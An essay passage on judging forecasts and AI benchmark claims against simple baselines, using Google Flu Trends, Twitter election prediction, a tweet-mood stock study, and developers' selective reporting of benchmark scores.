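Katsikopoulos and colleagues concluded that simple rules can predict better than complex models when conditions change quickly. The journal published four commentaries, which accepted the need to test against simple rules, but some disputed the wider lesson. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argued that the rule does well because it adapts, not because it is simple. If flu moves to a new level, a model tied to the old average will be wrong every week until someone updates it, while the rule is wrong once and then catches up. A complex model can be built to adapt too. Castle also noted that the rule cannot forecast an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases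 double every week, its estimate is always half the true number, at a time when a health service most needs a good one.

Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, objected that the evidence came from a single series of flu figures and that the rule had been tested against few other methods. They also wanted forecasts to include a range of likely values, and recommended combining several models.

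In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested versions of the rule that continue all or part of the latest week's change. For example, if the last two figures were 3.1 and 3.9, the version that continues the whole change predicts 4.7. These versions reduced the mean absolute error only slightly. They also took a more moderate position than the slogan that one data point can beat big data, saying that simple and complex methods each suit some situations.

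The critics are right that one disease in one country can't establish a general lesson. But the case against Google Flu Trends holds without one. Over eight years, it was not more accurate than repeating last week's number, and it should have been, because it drew on billions of searches.

### Why the searches were still useful

A method can lose to its baseline and still have information that the baseline lacks. Preis and Moat (2014) tested for this in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*. They built a standard statistical model that estimated current flu levels from past ones, assuming that official figures came only one week late, and then added Google's estimates to it. They refitted both versions every week on the most recent data. Adding Google's estimates cut the out-of-sample error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how many past weeks the models could use.

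The 52.7% comes from models that used only four weeks of past data, too few for a model based on past flu levels to work well. With four weeks, that model's typical error was 0.137, compared with about 0.095 with eight weeks or more. The gain from adding search data was 21.3% with 16 weeks and 16.0% with 32 weeks. These lower figures are the better guide, because a weak baseline makes the gain from a new method look larger.

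Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, returned to individual search terms, which their model, ARGO, combines with past flu figures. ARGO refits itself every week on the previous two years of data. It penalises every term it uses, so most drop out, and on average it kept 14 of the 100 available search terms. Over 2009 to 2015, repeating last week's figure gave a mean absolute error of 0.201 points, which agrees with the later result of Katsikopoulos and colleagues. ARGO's error was 0.649 times that baseline, and the error of Google Flu Trends was 1.834 times the baseline.

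These results also suggest that the failure of Google Flu Trends varied by season. Its error was about five times that of the simple rule in 2012–13 but smaller than the rule's in 2013–14 and 2014–15. Although its estimates of how much flu there was were often wrong, it gave a better idea than the rule of whether flu was rising or falling. The correlation between estimated and actual week-to-week changes was 0.71 for Google Flu Trends and 0.44 for repeating last week's figure.

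Yang and colleagues designed ARGO after Google's errors had become public and tested it on past seasons, so it had an easier task than a system running live. Later results were mixed. Lu, Hattab and colleagues (2019), in *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States*, applied a version of ARGO to 37 states. Its typical error was smaller than that of Google Flu Trends in every state, but in percentage terms it did not generally beat a model that used only the past 52 weeks of flu figures. Another version, which also used flu levels in other states, beat that model on most measures in 36 of the 37 states. Both versions also used electronic health records, so their accuracy cannot be credited to search data alone. Ning, Hussain and Wang (2024), in *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, extended the method by adding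 a step that groups similar search terms.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that critics had judged the system against a goal it was never meant to meet, since Google had offered it as a supplement to official reports. They corrected its estimates using the previous three weeks of official and Google figures, which reduced the mean squared error, a measure that gives large misses extra weight. The error fell by 44% across four seasons, excluding 2012–13, when it fell from 5.753 to 0.617. Adding the corrected estimates to a standard forecasting model also improved forecasts for each of the next four weeks.

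Kandula and Shaman also wrote that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first reports, but this is doubtful. The corrected estimates had an error of 0.215, which falls between the two errors the paper gives for the first reports, 0.143 in one table and 0.301 in another. The second table covers estimates made a week ahead, so the 0.301 may not describe the first reports themselves. This doubt does not affect the corrected estimates' improvement over Google's raw estimates.

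Google Flu Trends failed as a replacement for official figures, but its search data was useful when added to them. Google could have found this out before launch by including the CDC's latest figures in its tests.

### Simple baselines for AI systems

Some baselines for AI systems need no computing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If 95 of 100 scans are healthy, calling every scan healthy is right 95% of the time but never finds a disease. A system that beats these baselines may still be worse than a cheap tool that people already have, such as a search engine or last year's model.

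For an AI agent, a more demanding baseline is the same language model without the extra software around it. Suppose an agent that plans, writes code and criticises its own work solves 60 of 100 programming tasks, while the language model inside it solves 40 with one attempt at each. Some of that 20-task difference may come from extra attempts, because the agent calls the model ten times per task. A fair comparison would give the plain model ten attempts too.

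How much the extra attempts help depends on the tasks. Suppose the model always solves 30 of them, never solves another 30, and has a 25% chance on each attempt at the remaining 40. With one attempt per task, it solves 30 + 10 = 40 tasks on average. With ten independent attempts, its chance of solving a task in the last group at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If the user can test each attempt and keep one that passes, the plain model solves about 68 tasks, and the agent's planning and self-criticism have made the results worse.

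This baseline, called repeated sampling, works only where a right answer is easy to recognise. A programmer can run tests, and a computer can check a formal proof, but a lawyer with ten drafts of a contract has to read them all. For contracts, the fair baseline might be a single draft, or ten drafts plus the cost of the lawyer's time.

The baseline also needs a fair amount of effort. A developer who spends months on an agent and an afternoon on the instructions for the plain model has made the same kind of comparison as the four-week flu model. But simple baselines add little when a system does something no earlier method could do. If an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, there is no need to compare it with guessing.

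### How people set the human baseline

When researchers compare a model with people, the people's score is called a human baseline. This score depends on who the people are, what they earn and how the researchers time them.

METR's 2025 trial with experienced software developers handled the first of these well, because the same people worked on the same projects with and without AI. If METR had compared the developers using AI with programmers who had never seen the code, the newcomers would probably have needed longer, and AI might have seemed to save time that the developers' experience had saved.

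The follow-up shows how a baseline can be distorted even when the basic design stays the same. The tasks that participants held back may well have been the ones that take longest without AI. Leaving them out makes the human baseline look faster than it should and the benefit of AI look smaller. The cut in pay probably added to this problem, but low pay can also distort a baseline in the other direction. People on a low hourly rate have little reason to hurry or do their best, which makes a model look better by comparison.

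Task times are also hard to measure when people do other work while an agent is running, as in METR's follow-up, or when they give up. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, in two, three and four hours, and two stop after eight hours without an answer. Those who finished took three hours on average. Counting the other two at eight hours each raises the average to five, and even that is too low, because they would have needed longer. A model reported to do "three-hour tasks" might therefore be doing tasks that two in five people could not do in a working day.

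The number of attempts should match too. It is unfair to compare the best of a model's ten attempts with one attempt by one person, or a model's average with the best of ten experts, unless the claim is about beating the best expert. Several of these choices can be justified, so the developer should settle them before testing the model. A developer who waits until the scores are in can often find a group of people, time limit or number of attempts that makes the model the winner.

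## Find the choices made after the result was known: elections

Researchers who study a past election already know who won when they decide which parties to include, which days to cover and how to score the match. They can make each decision in good faith and still end up with a method that fits only that election. The 2009 German tweet count is the clearest example, because another group had collected its own tweets during the same campaign and could change one decision at a time.

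### The German count, rebuilt

Tumasjan and colleagues collected tweets from 13 August to 19 September 2009 that named one of the six parties in the German parliament or a prominent politician from one of them. They treated each party's share of party mentions as a prediction of its share of the vote. They ignored votes for all other parties, so both sets of shares add up to 100%. The journal version of the study, *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2011), reports an average gap of 1.65 percentage points between predicted and actual vote shares, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 points for the last polls from six research institutes.

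Jungherr and colleagues found 178,825 mentions of the six parties over the same dates, compared with 102,666 in the original data. They could not explain the difference because the original paper did not describe its method for collecting the tweets. But the error in their version was 1.51 points, slightly lower than the published error. Nobody had miscounted, and the result was reproducible as long as the other decisions stayed the same.

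They then added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy and had many supporters online. It received more mentions than any other party, so the method predicted that it would win the election.

| Party | Gap in the original count | Share of mentions, with Pirates | Share of votes, with Pirates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 1.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 9.8 |
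| CSU (their Bavarian sister party) | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 2.2 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 1.7 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Left Party | 0.3 | 8.3 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Greens | 3.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| Pirate Party | – | 34.8 | 2.1 | 32.7 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.65 | | | 9.4 |

The seven gaps in the last column add up to 65.5, an average of 9.36. The Pirates' gap is half of the 65.5. The shares must add up to 100%, so every mention of the Pirates lowers the other parties' shares, which produces the other half.

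One could reasonably defend leaving the Pirates out, since few observers expected them to enter parliament and anyone could have written down the rule "parties already in parliament" before the vote. Jungherr and colleagues replied that the original paper did not justify its choice. They added that if the researchers had dismissed the Pirates because of the polls, the method depended on polls and was not an independent alternative to them. A bigger problem is that the rule removes the most informative case. The paper claimed that mentions reflect votes, and large, established parties usually get plenty of both, so a party with a great many mentions and few votes is a better test of that claim.

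### Moving the dates

The original paper also gave no reason for its dates. The period it covered began on an ordinary Thursday and ended eight days before the election. Jungherr and colleagues tried other periods on their own data, again leaving out the Pirate Party.

| Tweets counted | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 13 August – 19 September (the original dates) | 1.51 |
| 20 August – 19 September | 1.62 |
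| 27 August – 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 – 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 – 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 – 19 September | 3.34 |
| 13 August – 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |

The published dates gave the lowest error of the seven. This does not show that anyone searched for them, since a research group may stop collecting tweets for practical reasons. The 3.34 also comes from a harsh test, since few people would base a forecast on three days of tweets. The last row matters more because counting until election day is the obvious choice, and with those dates the method did worse than all six polls.

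The original researchers replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2012) that their data and analyses supported their conclusions. Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, was not persuaded. He wrote in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) that they had toned down their conclusions by saying that tweets should complement polls, not replace them, and that prediction had not been their main finding. The first criticism is unfair, because the 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter could complement polls. The second is fairer, because that paper's title begins with "Predicting Elections".

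In the journal version, Tumasjan and colleagues gave a more substantial defence. They compared Twitter to a financial market, where prices can be accurate even though traders are not a representative sample of the public. They argued that Twitter users repeat messages they find valuable and follow people whose information is good, so individual biases might cancel out. Their own data give reason to doubt this. Of the 14,056 accounts that mentioned a party, 547 wrote 44% of the messages, and accounts with the name of one of the two largest parties in their username mostly wrote about that party. The researchers thought this made it more impressive that the total came out right, but with only one election, it could equally have been a coincidence.

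### The same methods in other elections

*Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2011) tested this by applying two published methods to six closely fought US Senate races in 2010, without adjusting them to the results. Both methods needed small changes to suit races between two main candidates. One was the German tweet count. The other was sentiment analysis, in which a program uses lists of positive and negative words to decide whether a tweet is favourable. A tweet counted as support for a candidate if it was positive about them or negative about their opponent.

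The tweet count and sentiment analysis each gave the correct winner in three of the six races. The average error was 17.1 points for the tweet count and 7.6 for sentiment analysis, compared with 2 to 3 points for professional polls. Three of the races had an incumbent, a candidate who already held the seat, and all three incumbents won. In those races the tweet count was right twice and sentiment analysis once, so predicting a win for the incumbent would have been more accurate than either method.

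In the Massachusetts race, the researchers could easily have reported a success by including tweets sent after the election. Scott Brown, a Republican, beat Martha Coakley, a Democrat, with 52.4% of the votes cast for the two of them. He had 53.3% of the tweets that the researchers had collected about one candidate or the other, less than a point from his share of the vote. However, the collection included ten hours after the election, when many people were tweeting about his victory. In the six days before the vote, Coakley led with 53.9% of the tweets.

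Sentiment analysis of the tweets sent before the vote correctly named Brown as the winner and was only 1.1 points off. Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello checked the program's labels in a longer paper on the same races, *How (Not) To Predict Elections*. They read 2,259 of the tweets and found that the program had labelled 36.9% correctly, barely better than choosing at random among positive, negative and neutral, so the accurate forecast was based on labels that were mostly wrong. They also gave it 925 tweets from an organised smear campaign against Coakley, and it labelled more of them positive than negative.

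The researchers could also choose how to score their predictions. In Kentucky, the tweet count correctly predicted that Rand Paul would win, but it gave him 95.3% of the vote when he received 55.7%, an error of almost 40 points. In California, sentiment analysis was off by only 6.3 points but predicted the wrong winner. A researcher who could decide after the election whether to report winners or average errors could call either prediction a success.

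Gayo-Avello had also applied the published methods to tweets from the 2008 presidential election. They predicted that Barack Obama would win every state he examined, including Texas, which Obama lost. Young people in cities wrote a disproportionate share of the tweets, and they strongly favoured Obama. Correcting for age reduced the error of sentiment analysis from 13.1 to 11.6 points, according to *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012). Assuming each state would vote as it had in the previous election gave an error of 5.9 points.

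For 2008 he could check individual voters, because a website had invited people to tweet their vote. Sentiment analysis was right about 88.8% of the people it classed as Obama voters, but only 17.7% of those it classed as voters for the Republican, John McCain. Supporters of the method had argued that such mistakes would cancel out with enough tweets, but mistakes can't cancel out if most of them favour the same candidate.

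### A hard baseline, and no forecasts

Incumbency was a strong baseline beyond these six races. Incumbents won 84.5% of congressional races in 2010 and, according to Metaxas and colleagues, 91.6% in 2008. After the 2010 elections, news reports called social media remarkably accurate because it had picked the winners of 74% of House races and 81% of Senate races. Picking the incumbents would have been more accurate. Google searches did no better than tweets. In one group of races, search volume identified 81% of the winners in 2008 but 34% in 2010.

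Gayo-Avello proposed using the previous election's result as the baseline prediction for elections where vote shares matter more than the winner. His meta-analysis compares this baseline with predictions from tweet counts in six elections.

| Election | Error from repeating the last result | Error from counting tweets |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 |
| German parliament, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 |
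| US Senate, 2010 (six races) | 8.85 | 17.12 |
| Irish parliament, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 |
| Singapore parliament, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 |

Tweet counts succeeded in three elections and failed in three. Gayo-Avello thought the successes could be due to chance. The German count still predicted the outcome better than the previous election's result did, and it would have done so with any of the seven sets of dates above. Tweet counts probably contain some information, since people talk more about parties that matter. But forecasters need to know before a vote whether to trust the count, and nobody could have said in advance which three elections it would get right.

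Even a record of three out of six may be too favorable, because researchers tend to publish successes and not failures, and those who repeated the German method elsewhere had also left out minor parties. A more basic problem is that every paper in Gayo-Avello's surveys had appeared after the election it covered. He had "not found a single paper predicting a future result". Since there is nearly always an election coming up somewhere, he advised anyone with a method to use it on the next one.

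### Attention and support

The German researchers' critics returned to the question using data from the next federal election, in 2013. In *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017) included eight parties, including the Pirates and the new anti-euro party Alternative for Germany (AfD). They started with 1.39 million political tweets sent by German-language Twitter users between 1 July and election day, and compared several ways of estimating votes from mentions.

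| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 1.07 |
| Result of the 2009 election | 3.58 |
| Mentions of party names | 7.36 |
| Mentions in hashtags | 9.68 |
| Positive mentions (three ways of identifying them) | 13.08 to 16.77 |

Counting only favourable tweets made the predictions worse, even when people judged the tweets by hand. The Pirates and the AfD had especially enthusiastic supporters online, so their predicted shares rose most. The Pirates received 29% of hashtag mentions and 2.2% of the vote.

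The researchers argue that mentions measure attention to a party rather than support for it. The Liberals are the clearest example. On 15 September they unexpectedly won no seats in the Bavarian state parliament, and mentions of them rose sharply as people began to ask whether they would also lose all their seats in the national parliament. Over the whole period, the party's share of mentions was almost 12 percentage points higher than its share of the vote. Mentions of the two largest parties peaked on the day of the televised debate between their leaders. Polls hardly moved all summer, and daily mentions had no consistent relationship with poll results.

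Tweet counts can therefore predict an election result even if they measure attention, because in many elections the parties that get the most attention also have the most support. Earlier studies had checked whether mentions were related to votes, but not whether they were related more closely to something else, which is a test of discriminant validity. Jungherr and colleagues caution that they studied a single uneventful campaign in a country where few people used Twitter, and that the match could be better elsewhere.

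### The studies that reported success

Tumasjan and colleagues cite two reports of success elsewhere. In one, on the 2010 British election, mentions of candidates predicted the parties' national vote shares with an average error of 1.75 points, better than most polls. In the other, a Japanese study, the most mentioned candidate won in more than 80% of constituencies. These results make it unlikely that the German match was pure chance. But the Japanese figure needs the same comparison as the American ones, because incumbents are likely to get both more mentions and more votes.

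Jahanbakhsh and Moon (2014), in *The Predictive Power of Social Media*, collected about 32 million tweets before the US presidential election of 2012. They objected that the 234,697 tweets about the Massachusetts race were too few to represent the voters. More tweets reduce random error but don't correct for any difference between the people who tweet and the people who vote. Only about 140,000 of the 32 million tweets came with a location, so the researchers had far fewer to use for individual states.

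Their sentiment analysis named the winner in 76% of states, which they considered a success. They also mention that Intrade, a website where people bet on events, was right about every state except Florida and Virginia. A forecaster who assumed that each state would choose the same party as in 2008 would also have been wrong about only two states, Indiana and North Carolina, matching Intrade's score of 96%.

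Tweets may be more useful when added to other information, as searches were for flu. Gayo-Avello's surveys describe a model of the 2010 US elections that predicted about 81% of races correctly using facts such as a candidate's party and incumbency. Adding the candidates' own tweets and their connections on Twitter raised this to 88%, a worthwhile gain if it holds for new elections. But Metaxas and colleagues point out that the same study reports a lower result, 49 correct predictions out of 63, or 77.7%.

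### How much the best of ten exaggerates

Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable results. AI developers have more opportunity for it than election researchers, who have to wait years for another election. A developer can train and test ten versions of a model between two announcements, then publish only the highest score.

How much this inflates the score depends on the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, and their scores differ only because of independent random errors that follow a bell curve. Each has a 50% chance of scoring above its true level, so the chance that at least one does is 99.9%.

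A typical value for the best score is the level that has a 50% chance of being above all ten scores. Each version's score must then have a 0.933 probability of falling below that level, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. On a bell curve, the level is 1.5 standard errors above the true score. The average of the best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard errors.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
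|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The second version adds more than half a standard error, about as much as going from 20 versions to 100. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without hundreds of attempts.

For example, suppose visitors to a website compare each version with a rival model and vote for the better answer. All ten versions are exactly as good as the rival, so each should win 50% of the votes. With 1,000 votes per version, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The top-scoring version will win about 52.4% on average, and the developer can announce that its model beats the rival. With 4,000 votes per version, the standard error halves, and the top-scoring version wins about 51.2%.

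The calculation assumes that chance affects each version's score independently. On an ordinary benchmark, all versions answer the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores. Choosing the highest score then inflates the result less than the table suggests.

In practice some versions really are better than others, so testing several and releasing the best is good engineering. Suppose the true differences between versions are about as large as the random errors. The highest scorer of ten will then score about 2.2 standard errors above the average version, and about half of that lead will be real. To estimate how much is real, the developer can test the chosen version again and publish only the new score, because luck in the first test does not carry over to the second.

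### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this kind of selection had distorted Chatbot Arena, one of the most quoted rankings in AI. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rank. According to the paper, the site had let a few large developers privately test many versions of a model before release and publish only the chosen version's result. Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received more of the data from visitors' conversations, which could help them adapt their models to what those visitors liked.

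The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness. They said their policy on testing unreleased models was public and that other developers could submit models too. They also said it would make no sense to list models the public could not use.

These are reasonable answers to the complaint that some companies received special treatment, but they don't resolve the statistical problem. If every developer tests ten versions and reports the best, the rules are equal but all the scores are still too high. Developers that can afford to test more versions also gain more. The operators could keep private testing and remove most of the problem by ranking each released model only on votes cast after its release. They could also publish the number of versions tested, without naming the ones the developer dropped.

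### Which benchmarks developers choose to show

A developer that tests only one version of its model can still choose which scores to announce. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

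Readers comparing two new models will therefore often find that the developers reported different tests. Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench was introduced as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or agentic ability, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Relabeling a test lets a developer use its score to support whatever it wants to say about a new model.

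Developers had also helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. This can be innocent, since a company working on a new ability may have to build the first test of it. But the company then decides both what the test covers and whether to publish the score.

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison. Their figures are consistent with this, but they don't show how many bad scores developers left out, because nobody outside the companies knows which tests they ran. Developers also have good reasons to report different tests. A model that produces images needs different tests from one that writes code, and a test that every model passes is no longer worth reporting. The study covered announcements but not model cards, which are longer technical documents that often accompany a release and may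 contain more results. If a developer highlights six scores in a blog post and lists forty in the model card, readers can check its selection.

### Questions that expose the choices

In the German case, the critics needed no access to the original researchers' computers. They asked what else the researchers could reasonably have done, and tried it. A reader can ask similar questions about an AI announcement:

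- **What did the developer leave out, and by what rule?** The rule should make sense to someone who has not seen the scores. "We removed questions with two correct answers" does, if the developer removed them for every model. "We removed questions that did not reflect the model's ability" does not.
- **Does the result survive a small change?** In AI the equivalents of the German dates are the wording of the instructions, the time limit and the number of attempts. If a model leads under only one combination of these, the claim should name that combination.
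- **How many versions did the developer test?** If the answer is more than one, ask whether the published score comes from the test that picked the winner or from a new one.
- **Which benchmarks were in the developer's previous announcement?** If one has disappeared, someone else may have run it on the new model. A missing test that most models already pass is no cause for concern, but a missing test on which competitors recently improved may be.
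- **Who made the benchmark, and do its makers describe it as the announcement does?** The benchmark's own paper usually answers both questions in its first page or two.
- **Would a different score change the headline?** A model can win more comparisons than its rival and still make worse mistakes, much as the tweet count picked the winner in Kentucky and missed the result by 40 points.
- **When did the developer decide all this?** A dated plan from before the test is the best answer. Without one, a developer can still report the results of the other choices it might have made, as Jungherr and colleagues did for the German dates.

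## Count the test cases and the attempts: the stock market

A score on a clearly defined task can beat a sensible baseline and still be due in large part to luck. How much luck could have helped depends on how many cases the test included and how many attempts were made to get the published result. The Twitter mood study gives enough detail to count all of the cases but only some of the attempts.

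### How the mood study worked

Bollen and colleagues started with tweets from about 2.7 million users, posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept those with phrases that suggest a mood, such as "I feel" or "makes me", and dropped any with web links. They then scored each day's tweets with OpinionFinder, an existing program that counted positive and negative words, and GPOMS, which they built to score six moods: Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. For GPOMS, they expanded 72 mood words from a psychological questionnaire to 964 terms by adding words that often appeared near them on web pages.

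The scores reacted sensibly to known events. Calm fell on the day before the presidential election, and Happy rose on Thanksgiving.

The researchers then tested whether past moods helped predict the Dow. One equation predicted each day's change in the index from its changes on previous days. A second equation added the mood scores from those previous days. Economists call this comparison a Granger causality test, although it shows only whether one series helps predict another, not whether one causes the other. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of an improvement in prediction at least as large as the one observed if past moods carried no information about the index.

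Calm did best in these tests, so the researchers gave it and the previous three days of the Dow to a neural network, a program that can learn more complicated relationships. They trained the network on data up to 28 November and tested it on 1 to 19 December. They chose those weeks because the market had settled and nothing unusual was happening.

### Thirteen days out of fifteen

The network predicted the direction correctly on 13 of the 15 test days, or 86.7%. The original abstract gave 87.6%, which is impossible with 15 test days. Bollen and colleagues corrected the abstract in the 2011 journal version but left the old figure in their calculation of statistical significance.

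Fifteen coin tosses can produce 32,768 different sequences of heads and tails. Of these, 105 have exactly 13 heads, 15 have 14, and one has 15. The chance of guessing at least 13 of 15 days correctly is therefore 121 in 32,768, or 0.37%, so pure guessing is an unlikely explanation.

But 15 days are too few to measure the method's accuracy precisely. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which works well for small samples, runs from about 62% to 96%. The data therefore fit a method that is right on five days out of eight as well as one that is almost never wrong.

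A coin flip is also too weak a baseline, as the paper's results show. The researchers tested eight versions of the network on the same 15 days.

| Information added to past Dow values | Days correct out of 15 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Positive and negative words | 11 |
| Calm | 13 |
| Calm and Alert | 9 |
| Calm and Sure | 7 |
| Calm and Vital | 9 |
| Calm and Kind | 11 |
| Calm and Happy | 12 |

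Without Twitter data, the network was right on 11 days, so the only evidence for Calm in this test is a net gain of two days. The paper does not list the daily predictions, but in the case most favourable to Calm, adding it corrected two of the network's mistakes and introduced none. If each change were equally likely to help or to hurt, there would be a one in four chance that both helped.

Bollen and colleagues considered whether they had picked a lucky period. Their data contained about 10.9 periods of this length, and they put the chance of such a result in at least one of them at 3.4%. They did not allow for having tried seven versions with mood data. If those versions were independent, the same calculation would give about 22%. The versions share most of their inputs, so the true chance is between 3.4% and 22%.

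### Forty-nine tests of mood

The Granger tests raise the problem of multiple comparisons, which is that some tests will succeed by chance if enough are run. Bollen and colleagues ran 49 tests. They tested seven mood series, six from GPOMS and one from OpinionFinder, each using one to seven days of past mood. These are the p-values, with those below 0.10, the paper's more lenient threshold, in bold.

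| Mood series | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days | 6 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive/negative | **0.085** | 0.268 | 0.436 | 0.218 | 0.300 | 0.446 | 0.620 |
| Calm | 0.272 | **0.013** | **0.022** | **0.030** | **0.036** | **0.065** | 0.157 |
| Alert | 0.952 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Sure | 0.648 | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.381 |
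| Vital | 0.120 | 0.369 | 0.418 | 0.475 | 0.553 | 0.682 | 0.713 |
| Kind | 0.848 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Happy | 0.388 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 0.173 | **0.081** | 0.150 |

Seven of the 49 tests passed. If mood carried no information, each test would still have a 10% chance of passing, so we would expect 4.9 passes. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce seven or more passes about 21% of the time.

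But the tests are not independent. The test with three days of Calm uses all the data in the two-day test, so if one passes, the other probably will too. Kind and Alert show the same effect in the other direction, with all 14 of their p-values above 0.84. The expected number of passes is still 4.9, but passes tend to come in runs, so five in a row for Calm are much weaker evidence than five passes in independent tests would be.

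This also makes it hard to correct for the number of tests. The lowest p-value is 0.013. Among 49 independent tests, at least one would be that low by chance 47% of the time. If the seven tests of each mood amount to a single test, the figure is about 9%. The correct figure is probably somewhere in between, so Calm is worth testing in another study, but its ability to predict the market is not established.

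The count of 49 is a minimum. Members of the same group had already scored tweets from August to December 2008 on six differently named moods, including tension, anger and fatigue, and compared the scores with share and oil prices (Bollen, Pepe and Mao, 2009, *Modeling public mood and emotion*). According to Lachanski and Pav, a later presentation mentioned that GPOMS had gone through many versions. Nobody outside the group knows how many of those versions the researchers compared with the Dow.

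The paper does not make clear how many days the 49 tests covered. The table's title gives the period as 28 February to 3 November, which Lachanski and Pav count as 178 trading days. A footnote gives the length of the series as 64 days, which is the number of trading days from 1 August to 30 October. The paper reports a stronger result for Calm in that shorter period (p = 0.009).

### The tweets, bought again

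The researchers gave no reason for starting on 28 February 2008, although Lachanski and Pav say the researchers had tweets from 2006 onwards. Lachanski and Pav bought from Twitter all the tweets from 2007 and 2008 that contained the same phrases and no links. Their series begins on 19 July 2007 because some earlier days had no usable tweets. They chose that date before analysing the longer series.

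They measured calmness by counting calm and anxious words, and separately with a standard software package. They then repeated the Granger tests on the original period and on the period extended back to July 2007.

| Days of past mood | Word count, original period | Word count, extended | Package, original period | Package, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.196 | 0.327 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.381 | 0.542 |
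| 3 | 0.054 | 0.204 | 0.069 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.294 | 0.107 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.277 |

Six of these ten p-values are below 0.10 in the original period, so the reported link had some basis in the data, but none are below 0.10 in the extended period. A real and steady effect should become easier to detect with more data. We would expect this pattern if the original dates happened to favor the link by chance. The tests also favored finding a mood effect, because Lachanski and Pav tried several ways of handling weekends and reported the lowest p-value each time.

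Another version of the word count, which rescaled each day's score against the ten days on either side, showed the opposite pattern. It passed two of its five tests in the extended period and none in the original one. This suggests that the passes depend more on how researchers process the tweets than on how calm people feel.

Lachanski and Pav also tested predictions on 40 later trading days, from 4 November to 31 December 2008. With models fitted to the extended period, adding mood raised the number of correct days from 24 to 25 in a simple model and lowered it from 27 to 23 in a more flexible one. Forty days is also a small sample, so the interval for 25 correct days is wide, from 47% to 76%. It rules out 86.7% accuracy for this measure but not a modest effect.

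Defenders of the original study could reply that mood might matter mainly in a recession, as earlier research on newspaper articles suggested. Most of the added months came before the recession or just after it began. Lachanski and Pav acknowledge that they had no tweets from after 2008 to test this.

### Scores that used the future

Bollen and colleagues rescaled their mood scores by comparing each day with the average of several days before and after it, so a day's score can depend on what happened later. Suppose calmness is 50 on Sunday and Monday, and a crash on Tuesday pushes it down to 20. The three-day average around Monday is 40, so Monday scores 10 above average. If shares had instead risen and calmness had reached 80, the average would be 60 and Monday would score 10 below. Monday's score therefore contains information about Tuesday that nobody had on Monday.

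Lachanski and Pav showed with simulations that this can create a correlation between today's mood and tomorrow's share prices when the only real effect runs from prices to mood. They could not show that it happened in the original study. When they rescaled their own series in a similar way, it did not predict the Dow in the original period. According to the journal version, the neural network used raw scores, so this flaw cannot explain the 13 days. The paper does not specify which scores went into the 49 tests, or how many days the average covered.

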